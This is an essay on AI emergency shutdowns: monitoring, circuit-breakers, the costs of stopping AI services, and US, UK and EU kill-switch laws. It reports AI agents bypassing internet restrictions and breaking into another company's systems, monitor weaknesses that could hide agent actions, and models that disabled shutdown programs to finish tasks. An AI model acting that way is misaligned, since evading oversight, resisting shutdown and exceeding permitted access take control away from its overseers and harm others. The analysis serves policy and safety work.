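OpenAI stopped tool use again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the pause covered all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training and "internal inference" 11 days later, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

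Customers apparently kept their service throughout. The Tribune's account mentions no interruption to products, and the word "internal" suggests that OpenAI stopped only its own use of the models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also distinguishes research settings from those in which customers use released models. The pause shows that a developer will stop valuable research over a contained incident. It is much weaker evidence that the same company would cut off paying customers, whose businesses might then have to stop.

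### Alarms that stop the machines

OpenAI has since made stopping the default when staff are unsure, as the guidance on volcanic ash did in Europe. Its monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. They don't have to prove that an emergency exists before they act, but a run could still continue for about an hour after the first detection.

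OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." On September 2, it told two members of Congress that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, but people still made the decision then, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The Tribune reports that OpenAI improved its shutdown systems before resuming work in October, but doesn't specify whether they can now operate without a human decision.

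An automatic stop fails if the monitor that triggers it misses the problem. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it made that estimate afterward, when it knew what to look for. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on the tests in question. Research by Anthropic and others, cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), has also found that this reasoning isn't always an accurate account of a model's goals.

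Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one past the monitor ten times. The monitor missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time, Axios reports. In October, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

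Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored inference uses. This is a substantial daily expense for the developer, but it doesn't fall on the hospitals and shops that would suffer in a broad shutdown.

### Circuit-breakers and escalating measures

Gruetzemacher thinks automatic stops suit some emergencies much better than others. He separates accidental loss of control from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally works against the people trying to control it. An accident might begin when many trading agents react to one another faster than anyone can follow, and disconnecting the agents from one another would end the problem.

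For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, which operators set up in advance. They trigger automatically and are easy to reset, like the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when a reading leaves its safe range. A circuit-breaker for AI might limit how many decisions an agent can make without a human check. If the circuit-breaker breaks, it should disconnect the system instead of leaving it running.

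He recommends that responders facing an adversary escalate in steps. They start by monitoring more closely and isolating particular systems, and if that fails, they cut networks and shut down computing infrastructure. More senior officials must authorize each more drastic step. The measures stay in place until responders have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting them too early brings back the original problem. OpenAI's restart in July had roughly this result on a small scale.

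People can reset a circuit-breaker once they have separated the systems involved, so its cost should be small and a false alarm tolerable. An escalating measure has no fixed end, and its cost grows while investigators search. Gruetzemacher therefore expects that circuit-breakers would be politically easy to install now, but that preparing escalating measures would require authority at the level of national security.

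Responders may struggle to tell during a crisis which kind of emergency they face. Gruetzemacher says it is very important to recognize the difference but doesn't explain how responders would do it. The July incident had features of both kinds. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, not to seize power, but they found new ways around the controls after the company's repairs, so a circuit-breaker that reset itself after an hour would have been a poor choice. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a compromise because an automatic alarm starts the clock but a person decides whether to stop.

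### Early use against late failure

Supporters of narrow measures argue that officials will use them early because they cost so little. The participants in RAND's exercise wanted plans for targeted shutdowns largely for this reason, and OpenAI's September pause fits the argument. Critics reply that narrow measures work only while the system is where its operator thinks it is. In the pessimistic case that Barnett and colleagues describe, copies of the system are on many unknown machines, and suspending an account or a model achieves little. Officials must then decide whether to order the costly broad shutdown they had hoped to avoid.

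The critics are right about the worst case, so narrow measures are not enough on their own. They are still useful because an early stop may prevent a system from spreading. The critics' more serious objection is that each failed attempt uses up time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes a case in which the person in charge correctly sees that a system has to stop, but the organization takes so long to approve the decision that the order comes too late. A plan with six steps could require six approvals, each of which could add delay.

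How much delay is acceptable depends on how sure officials are that the emergency is real. Suppose a broad shutdown would cost C, and officials can first spend a day on a narrow measure that costs almost nothing. The narrow measure has a probability q of reaching the system, and if it does, it averts as much damage as the broad shutdown would. If it fails, officials learn this the next day and order the broad shutdown, which by then averts a smaller share of the loss L. Call the drop in that share Δ. If the alarm is false, they never order the broad shutdown. With p as the probability of a real emergency, trying the narrow measure first is better when

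p·(1 − q)·(C + L·Δ) < C

In the earlier example, C is $70 billion, L is $10 trillion and p is 5%. If the narrow measure has an even chance of working, officials should try it first unless the delay lowers the share of the loss averted by more than about 0.27. The limit for waiting a day for better evidence was 0.13, so trying a measure that may well fail is still much better than doing nothing while waiting.

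If officials are certain that the emergency is real, the limit falls to 0.007, because they have no false alarm to avoid and each 0.01 of lost effectiveness adds $100 billion to the damage. They should then order the broad shutdown at once, unless the narrow measure is very likely to work or delay does almost no harm. The sensible order of steps therefore changes as evidence accumulates, and a plan that always starts with the mildest measure would be wrong for the clearest emergencies.

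This calculation also depends on officials finding out quickly when a narrow measure has failed. For 11 days in July, OpenAI's repair would have looked successful to anyone who wasn't monitoring the agents closely. Officials could guard against this by deciding beforehand what signs would count as failure and how long to wait for them. They could also prepare the wider order while the narrow one is under way, so that a failed attempt delays them by hours instead of days.

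### Making any stop cheaper

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* treats dependence as a fault in how an organization uses AI, and one the organization should correct before an emergency. One of its rules is that a deployment must never create technical or operational dependencies that prevent an emergency shutdown or a safe return to an earlier version. If such a dependency has already led to losses, the operator has to stop the system another way, such as by cutting its network connection or revoking its credentials, and then remove the dependency before using the system again.

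The paper analyzes coding agents inside an AI developer, reconstructed from public documents, so applying its rule to hospitals and banks goes beyond the case it studied. Following the rule would also be expensive. To be able to stop its customer-service agent at any moment, a company would need people who could answer the phones, and it may have bought the agent to avoid paying them. Few companies are likely to accept that cost voluntarily for an emergency that may never come. A weaker rule might apply only where an interruption could injure someone.

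Someone also needs the authority to order a fallback. According to the same paper, developers mention falling back to a weaker, trusted model or a human-led process in their published policies, but don't name who would order it. They do name an executive who can allow a model's internal use before a full audit is complete. Each company may have given someone the authority to order a fallback internally, as the paper acknowledges, but outsiders can't check.

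People should test a fallback under the conditions in which they would need it. An older model may misread instructions written for a newer one, and a manual procedure may need passwords that nobody has used for a year. Staff would discover both problems if they worked without the newest model for one morning a year. To prepare for a general AI stop, they would have to practice without any cloud-hosted model.

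Officials also need a list of services ranked by priority, which the players in RAND's exercise lacked. The list should show how long each service can wait and what other systems it needs, such as the one that checks its staff's passwords. It would also help in choosing what to restart first. When OpenAI moved its paused research to more secure machines in August, it put safety and alignment work first. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" and keeping them there until investigators have checked them. Investigators could use the list to decide which machines to check first.

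Keeping essential work on separate machines from AI reduces the need for exemptions. If a hospital's records system and the AI machines have separate power and network connections, officials can disconnect the AI without affecting the records. But a supplier could later undo this separation, without anyone in the hospital noticing, by adding a feature to the records system that relies on a model running on the AI machines.

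### A hospital group under three kinds of stop

A hypothetical hospital group uses AI in two ways. An agent running under the group's own account with an AI developer answers the phone and books appointments. Clinicians use a note-taking tool from a medical software company, which has its own account with the same developer. Both tools use the developer's newest model, which runs in a general-purpose data center where ordinary servers also hold the group's patient records. Investigators suspect the booking agent.

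| Service | Group's account suspended | Model suspended | Data center closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking agent | Stops | Stops unless it can use an older model | Stops |
| Note-taking tool | Keeps running | Stops unless it can use an older model | Stops |
| Patient records | Keep running | Keep running | Stop unless a copy elsewhere takes over |

Suppose the group receives 3,000 calls a day and the agent handles 2,000 of them. When the developer suspends the account, the remaining staff can answer 1,500 calls instead of their usual 1,000, so half the callers don't get through. Most can try again the next day, but someone with worsening symptoms may not know that she should call back. The group could reduce this danger with a recorded message that directs urgent callers to a separate line.

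Suspending the model also disables the note-taking tool. If 500 clinicians each spend another 45 minutes a day on their notes, the group loses 375 hours a day. Patients wait longer, and some appointments move to the following week. Switching to a tested older model would avoid most of this, provided clinicians knew about the change and checked its drafts more carefully.

Closing the data center is far more dangerous. Doctors may be unable to see a patient's allergies, current medicines or latest test results, and a mistake could kill someone within hours. Staff could record new information on paper forms, but they would still lack the existing records. The group would need an up-to-date copy of those records on machines outside the closed building, and staff who knew how to access it.

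Suspending the account is enough if the agent works only through that account. If the fault is in the model, the note-taking tool might have it too, and the developer would have to suspend the model. If the agent has already copied itself to machines elsewhere, closing the data center would not stop those copies, and the hospitals would lose their records while the emergency continued.

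## Legal powers to order a shutdown and how they weigh disruption

If the developer in the hospital example refused to suspend the booking agent, officials would need a legal power to compel it. No US statute gives them such a power specifically for AI, so the Commerce Department had to rely on export controls in June 2026. Legislators in Washington, California, London and Brussels have proposed or passed such powers. Only California's bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, expressly required anyone to consider, at the time of a shutdown, the damage it would cause, and it gave that duty to the developer rather than an official.

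### Who and what the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which followed the Hugging Face break-in, would apply to few companies. It covers a company if it offers others an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and if it earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic would easily qualify. A fast-growing new company would not be covered until the year after its sales reached $500 million, unless the Department of Homeland Security changed the definition in one of its required annual updates.

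Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend a suspicious account and shut the whole system down. The government would have no direct means of doing these things itself. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out any order, and officials would then check its compliance through audits, operating data or inspections.

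The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after a "covered incident," which means any of these:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
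- It pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

Three of these require no damage, so officials could act before anyone was hurt. Even on the low estimate, stopping all AI inference in the United States would cost at least three times the $100 million threshold each working day. An incident could therefore be serious enough to allow an order under the bill but not serious enough to make a broad shutdown worth its cost.

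Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count, so developers can look for dangerous behavior without triggering the law. Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026) describes experiments of this kind, in which some models altered or disabled a shutdown program to finish a task. But the Hugging Face break-in also began in a test. The sponsors cited it when they introduced the bill, yet Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover it. A court might decide that the exception ended when the agents broke into another company's computers, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but it would be safer to write that limit into the bill.

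### A suspected incident is not enough

The secretary can give an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred." The bill doesn't specify how sure the secretary must be. If a court read it as requiring that an incident had more likely than not occurred, officials would sometimes have to wait when acting would be better. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an incident has occurred that would cause $10 trillion in losses, and stopping all AI inference for a week would cost $2.5 billion and avert half of those losses. The expected benefit of stopping is $500 billion, but the secretary could not order it under that reading.

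The broad list of incidents makes this less of a problem. If investigators were certain that a model had hidden its actions from a monitor, that would be enough for an order, even if they didn't know whether a copy had escaped. The requirement would delay officials most when the evidence was indirect, such as unexplained network traffic that might have an innocent cause.

Companies could act at a lower threshold than the government. The bill tells the department to consider requiring a graduated set of measures for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. The measures range from slowing the system or disabling one capability to suspending it or shutting it down, and include moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. A developer with these measures in place might stop a suspect model days before the government had grounds to order it.

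### Where the bill considers disruption

When the department writes its rule on these shutdown capabilities, it must consider the risk that a measure "could disrupt critical infrastructure." The emergency order only has to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, with no similar duty to consider that risk.

Under the bill, proportionality depends on the incident, not on the order's side effects, so an official could reasonably conclude that a grave and urgent incident justified a drastic order whatever its effect on hospitals. A hospital's lawyer could still argue that no order is proportionate if it leaves doctors without patient records.

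US courts might still ask about cost. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency should have considered cost before finding it "appropriate and necessary" to regulate emissions from power plants. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), it had held that the agency could not consider cost when setting air quality standards, because the statute did not permit it. A judge could plausibly compare the word "proportionate" to the statutory language in either case, and an official deciding whether to order a shutdown would not know which reading would prevail.

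The bill lets companies contest an order, but the order stays in force meanwhile. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Customers get notice, as far as practicable, of how the order might affect them, but the bill gives them no right of appeal. The hospitals that would suffer most from a mistaken order would have to rely on the developer to make their case or find other grounds to sue.

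The bill also does not set an end date for an order or any conditions for lifting one. Officials could therefore leave a system off long after the danger had passed, because nobody would have to decide whether to restore it.

The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At Anthropic's October run rate, a little over two hours' sales would cover a day of the higher fine. The department could also ask the attorney general to sue, which would probably worry the company more than the fine. But a developer that expected to win an appeal might be tempted to keep its model running while the appeal was pending.

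### California's vetoed clause

California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of that model and its modified versions, wherever the developer controlled them. When carrying out a shutdown, the developer would have had to consider, "as appropriate," the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

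This wording comes closer than H.R. 9917's to a duty to weigh damage during an emergency. But it was weak, because "as appropriate" let the developer decide how much consideration was enough, and the bill didn't say what should happen if the disruption looked severe. The clause didn't give any official emergency power to order a shutdown, although the state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law.

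Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. He has since become more receptive, and the panel he set up in September 2026 will study how to implement a kill switch, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026).

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these laws already in force. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of tasks. It can fine a company that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's October run rate, 3% would be about $2.4 billion, or four months of the maximum fines for defying an order under H.R. 9917. The Commission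 has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

The Commission may request such measures "where necessary and appropriate." Article 93 doesn't mention disruption, but EU law requires the Commission's actions to be proportionate, so it should not request a model's withdrawal if a milder measure would work as well. A company could invoke this principle in court to argue that the Commission had ignored the effect on hospitals.

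The procedure suits an unsafe product better than a system that could copy itself overnight. The Commission may evaluate the model and hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting anything. National authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a particular AI system that presents a risk, but the deadline can be as long as 15 working days, which would be far too slow against a system that copies itself.

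### The British amendments

Two British proposals go further than any of these because they would let a minister close data centers. Both would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules protecting essential services from cyberattack. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the House of Commons version, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs, including a former Conservative science minister, supported it, as did the campaign group Control AI.

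Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar clause in the House of Lords as an amendment to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). His version also places duties on companies that deploy AI on a large scale, while Sobel's applies mainly to data center operators.

In either version, the minister needs only "reasonable grounds to believe" that there is an emergency, which is an easier standard to meet than a finding that an incident has occurred. But the minister must also have grounds to believe that an important computer network has already been compromised, that AI contributed, and that the result poses a catastrophic risk. An escaped model running inconspicuously on rented machines might not qualify.

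The definition of catastrophic risk includes "large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services." Closing a large data center could also cause such disruption, but neither clause requires the minister to weigh it against the disruption from the AI. Ordinary British public law might partly make up for this, since a court can overturn a decision that ignored something obviously important. Most other checks come afterward. The minister would have to give Parliament reasons within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both houses.

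Sobel's version also lets a company ask the High Court to cancel or change enforcement measures, or to award compensation. This right applies only when officials close premises or turn off systems because they believe a company has broken the rules or is about to. It does not cover the minister's original direction, so a company that obeyed the direction at once would have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

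Other parts of the clauses would make an order faster to carry out by requiring data centers to have the necessary equipment, a secure channel to the minister and regular emergency exercises. Restarting could be slow, though, because a data center would first have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another one. These requirements are sensible for the machines that ran the dangerous system, but if officials had closed the whole building, they could also keep a payment service offline during the investigation.

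The government rejected the idea in September 2026, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). The title quotes the practical objection that Britain can't protect itself by switching off its own machines if the dangerous system is in the United States. In July, the government defended the narrow scope of the existing rules, telling Parliament that it would "regulate only where we must," according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill includes a separate power to direct companies for national security purposes, but it isn't obvious that this would cover an AI developer. Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment partly to find out whether chatbots count as a regulated digital service.

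| Proposal or law | Who decides | Must they weigh disruption during an emergency? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | Not expressly; the order must be proportionate to the incident | In a House committee |
| California SB 1047 | Developer | Yes, "as appropriate" | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Sobel amendment | UK minister | Not expressly | Not added by the Commons |
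| Clement-Jones amendment | UK minister | Not expressly | Opposed by the government and not accepted in committee |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Indirectly, through the general rule of proportionality | In force |

The US bill dies if Congress doesn't pass it by January 3, 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. Its chances might be better then. Broadband Breakfast reports that House Democrats elected Ted Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, as their caucus chair in November, and Democrats will control both chambers in January. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form any AI legislation will take.

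In Britain, a later list of Lords amendments starts at clause 37, so the committee had by then passed the point where Clement-Jones's clause would go. Peers don't vote in that kind of committee, so it could not have accepted the clause over the government's objection. The rules let supporters try again at a later stage, when peers do vote.

### Why officials might be unable to cut the power

In their white paper of October 28, 2026, Colgan and colleagues argue that if the United States decided tomorrow that it had to cut an escaped AI system's electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. They focus on a moderately dangerous system running on machines that investigators can identify, because officials facing the end of civilization might ignore the legal obstacles.

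In that moderate case, officials would first have to rely on companies. The AI's developer might be unable to stop a copy running on someone else's machines, and the data center's operator might refuse or be impossible to reach. A court order could compel the operator, but it would take time. To cut the system's network connections, officials would have to reach many private companies, and the AI could keep communicating if they missed even one connection. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers for this as ill-suited, untested or both.

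Existing emergency laws would be difficult to use for an AI shutdown. The Communications Act allows the president to close facilities for wire communication during a war or the threat of one, but no president has used it to shut down part of the internet. Federal emergency powers over electricity exist mainly to keep power flowing and protect the grid. They might help if an AI were attacking power stations, but they are poorly suited to stopping an AI that is running on a rented server and stealing money.

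Even a lawful order to the electric company to cut a data center's power might not stop the machines. Data centers have batteries that take over the instant the power fails and generators that can run as long as they have fuel, often a day or more. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. Officials would need someone inside the site to turn off the generators, and a person with that access could usually turn off the suspect machines instead.

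This helps explain why the white paper ranks cutting grid power as the least precise and most costly response. An electric company can disconnect a building, or sometimes a group of buildings, but not a single model. If neighboring businesses shared the connection and had no generators, they would lose power at once while the AI kept running. A capable AI could use those hours to copy itself elsewhere.

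Colgan and colleagues offer an alternative explanation for delay. Even if a president, a governor and an electric company were all willing to accept the cost, the machines might still be running a week later. Colgan and colleagues do describe reluctance, but mainly among companies, as they expect that a developer might hesitate for commercial or legal reasons.

The June order against Anthropic only partly fits this explanation, because officials quickly found an existing law to use. However, Anthropic obeyed the order, whereas Colgan and colleagues are concerned with cases in which nobody who can stop the system will cooperate. A clever reading of export law would not help much in those cases.

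Legislation that gives officials the power to order a shutdown could help researchers tell whether officials delay mainly because they lack authority or because they fear the economic cost. Officials should act faster under the new law if authority was the main obstacle, and leave the power unused if they fear the cost. The two causes may also reinforce each other. An official who isn't sure an order is legal could expect blame for breaking the law as well as for the damage, and might hesitate over a cost that would otherwise have seemed acceptable.

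In the white paper's own example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model and runs it in a shared data center. Neither H.R. 9917 nor a better legal theory would solve this case. The firm probably doesn't earn $500 million from AI, so the bill wouldn't cover it. The bill would cover the model's developer, but the developer has no control over the adapted agent. The British amendments could apply to the data center itself, but shutting it down would also stop whatever else runs there.

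Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to compel a shutdown is through the courts. Before granting an injunction, a federal judge normally weighs the harm to each side and the public interest, and so would have to consider the disruption a shutdown would cause. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, for up to 14 days. But officials would need a legal claim, and if the AI has broken no clear rule, finding one could take longer than the hearing.

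### Critics and sponsors

Klaassen and Frazier object that kill-switch laws leave it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would stop and when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 is clearer about who than about what or when. It names the official and lists the incidents that would justify a shutdown, but "loss of control" covers any goal the developer didn't intend. Read literally, that could include a coding agent that deletes the wrong test file. Officials would presumably ignore such a case, but a government that disliked a company could use it as a pretext.

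The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats the danger as science fiction, opening with an imagined AI that has attacked air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. The scenario exposes a weakness in a law that relies on the developer to operate the switch. It is a weaker objection to having a switch at all, since the developer might need to use it well before the AI changed the passwords. A stronger objection is that hackers could attack any mechanism able to disable AI across the country. H.R. 9917 makes it harder to disable AI nationwide in a single attack because it leaves each company in charge of its own controls.

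The Indian Express reports that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical, partly because the systems run in data centers around the world. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supports emergency powers but thinks they address only half of Britain's problem, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. He points out that Britain depends on foreign suppliers, who could cut off its services. This happened under the June order, when the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models it was testing.

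Sponsors reply that a limited power is better than none. Clement-Jones called his proposal a "vital safety net," ITPro reports. Congressman Ted Lieu argues in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. This is a good answer to the bipartisan complaints about the Commerce Department's private letters. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* responds to the charge that such laws would stop innovation by arguing that companies could still develop useful products but would be accountable to the people who use them.

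None of these replies addresses the cost of a mistaken order. The bill's best answer is its graduated list of measures, but the department only has to consider requiring them. If it decided against requiring them, the secretary might have the legal power to order a narrow stop that no company could carry out.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a shutdown mechanism but would give developers most of the control over it, according to Világgazdaság. That avoids giving the government a new power over private firms. But developers are racing one another and would lose revenue from a shutdown, so their executives might be as reluctant as officials to order one.

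### Would a duty to weigh disruption help?

A duty to weigh disruption can prevent expensive mistakes, but only if officials can carry it out quickly. Suppose again that closing data centers for a week costs $70 billion and that there is a 5% chance of a $10 trillion emergency. Officials pause to check who would be affected, and one time in ten they find that stopping only the AI chips, for $2.5 billion, would work just as well. The check saves an average of $6.75 billion. But each percentage point by which the pause lowers the share of the loss that a shutdown averts adds $5 billion to the expected damage, so the check is narrowly worthwhile if the share falls by one point and not worthwhile if it falls by two.

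Officials can do most of the work of assessing the disruption before an emergency, by finding out which hospitals use which models and what they would do without them. H.R. 9917 is right to consider critical infrastructure when the rules are written, since a month's delay does little harm at that stage. Its weakness is that it doesn't require the secretary to consider the findings when issuing an order.

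A short written statement would fix this without much delay. The secretary could name the essential services an order was likely to stop and explain why a narrower order wouldn't do. To keep courts from turning the statement into a long study, the law could let the order take effect first and require the full assessment within, say, 48 hours. The law could also make the order expire after a week unless the secretary renewed it with better evidence. It makes sense to demand more justification for a longer shutdown, because it costs more and officials have had more time to check.

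The duty should also cover the harm from waiting. If officials had to explain only the damage a shutdown would do, a cautious official could always find a reason not to order one. H.R. 9917's reporting rule has this bias, because the secretary must explain each order to Congress but need not report a decision to leave a system running. Requiring reports on both kinds of decision would make it harder for officials to avoid blame by doing nothing.
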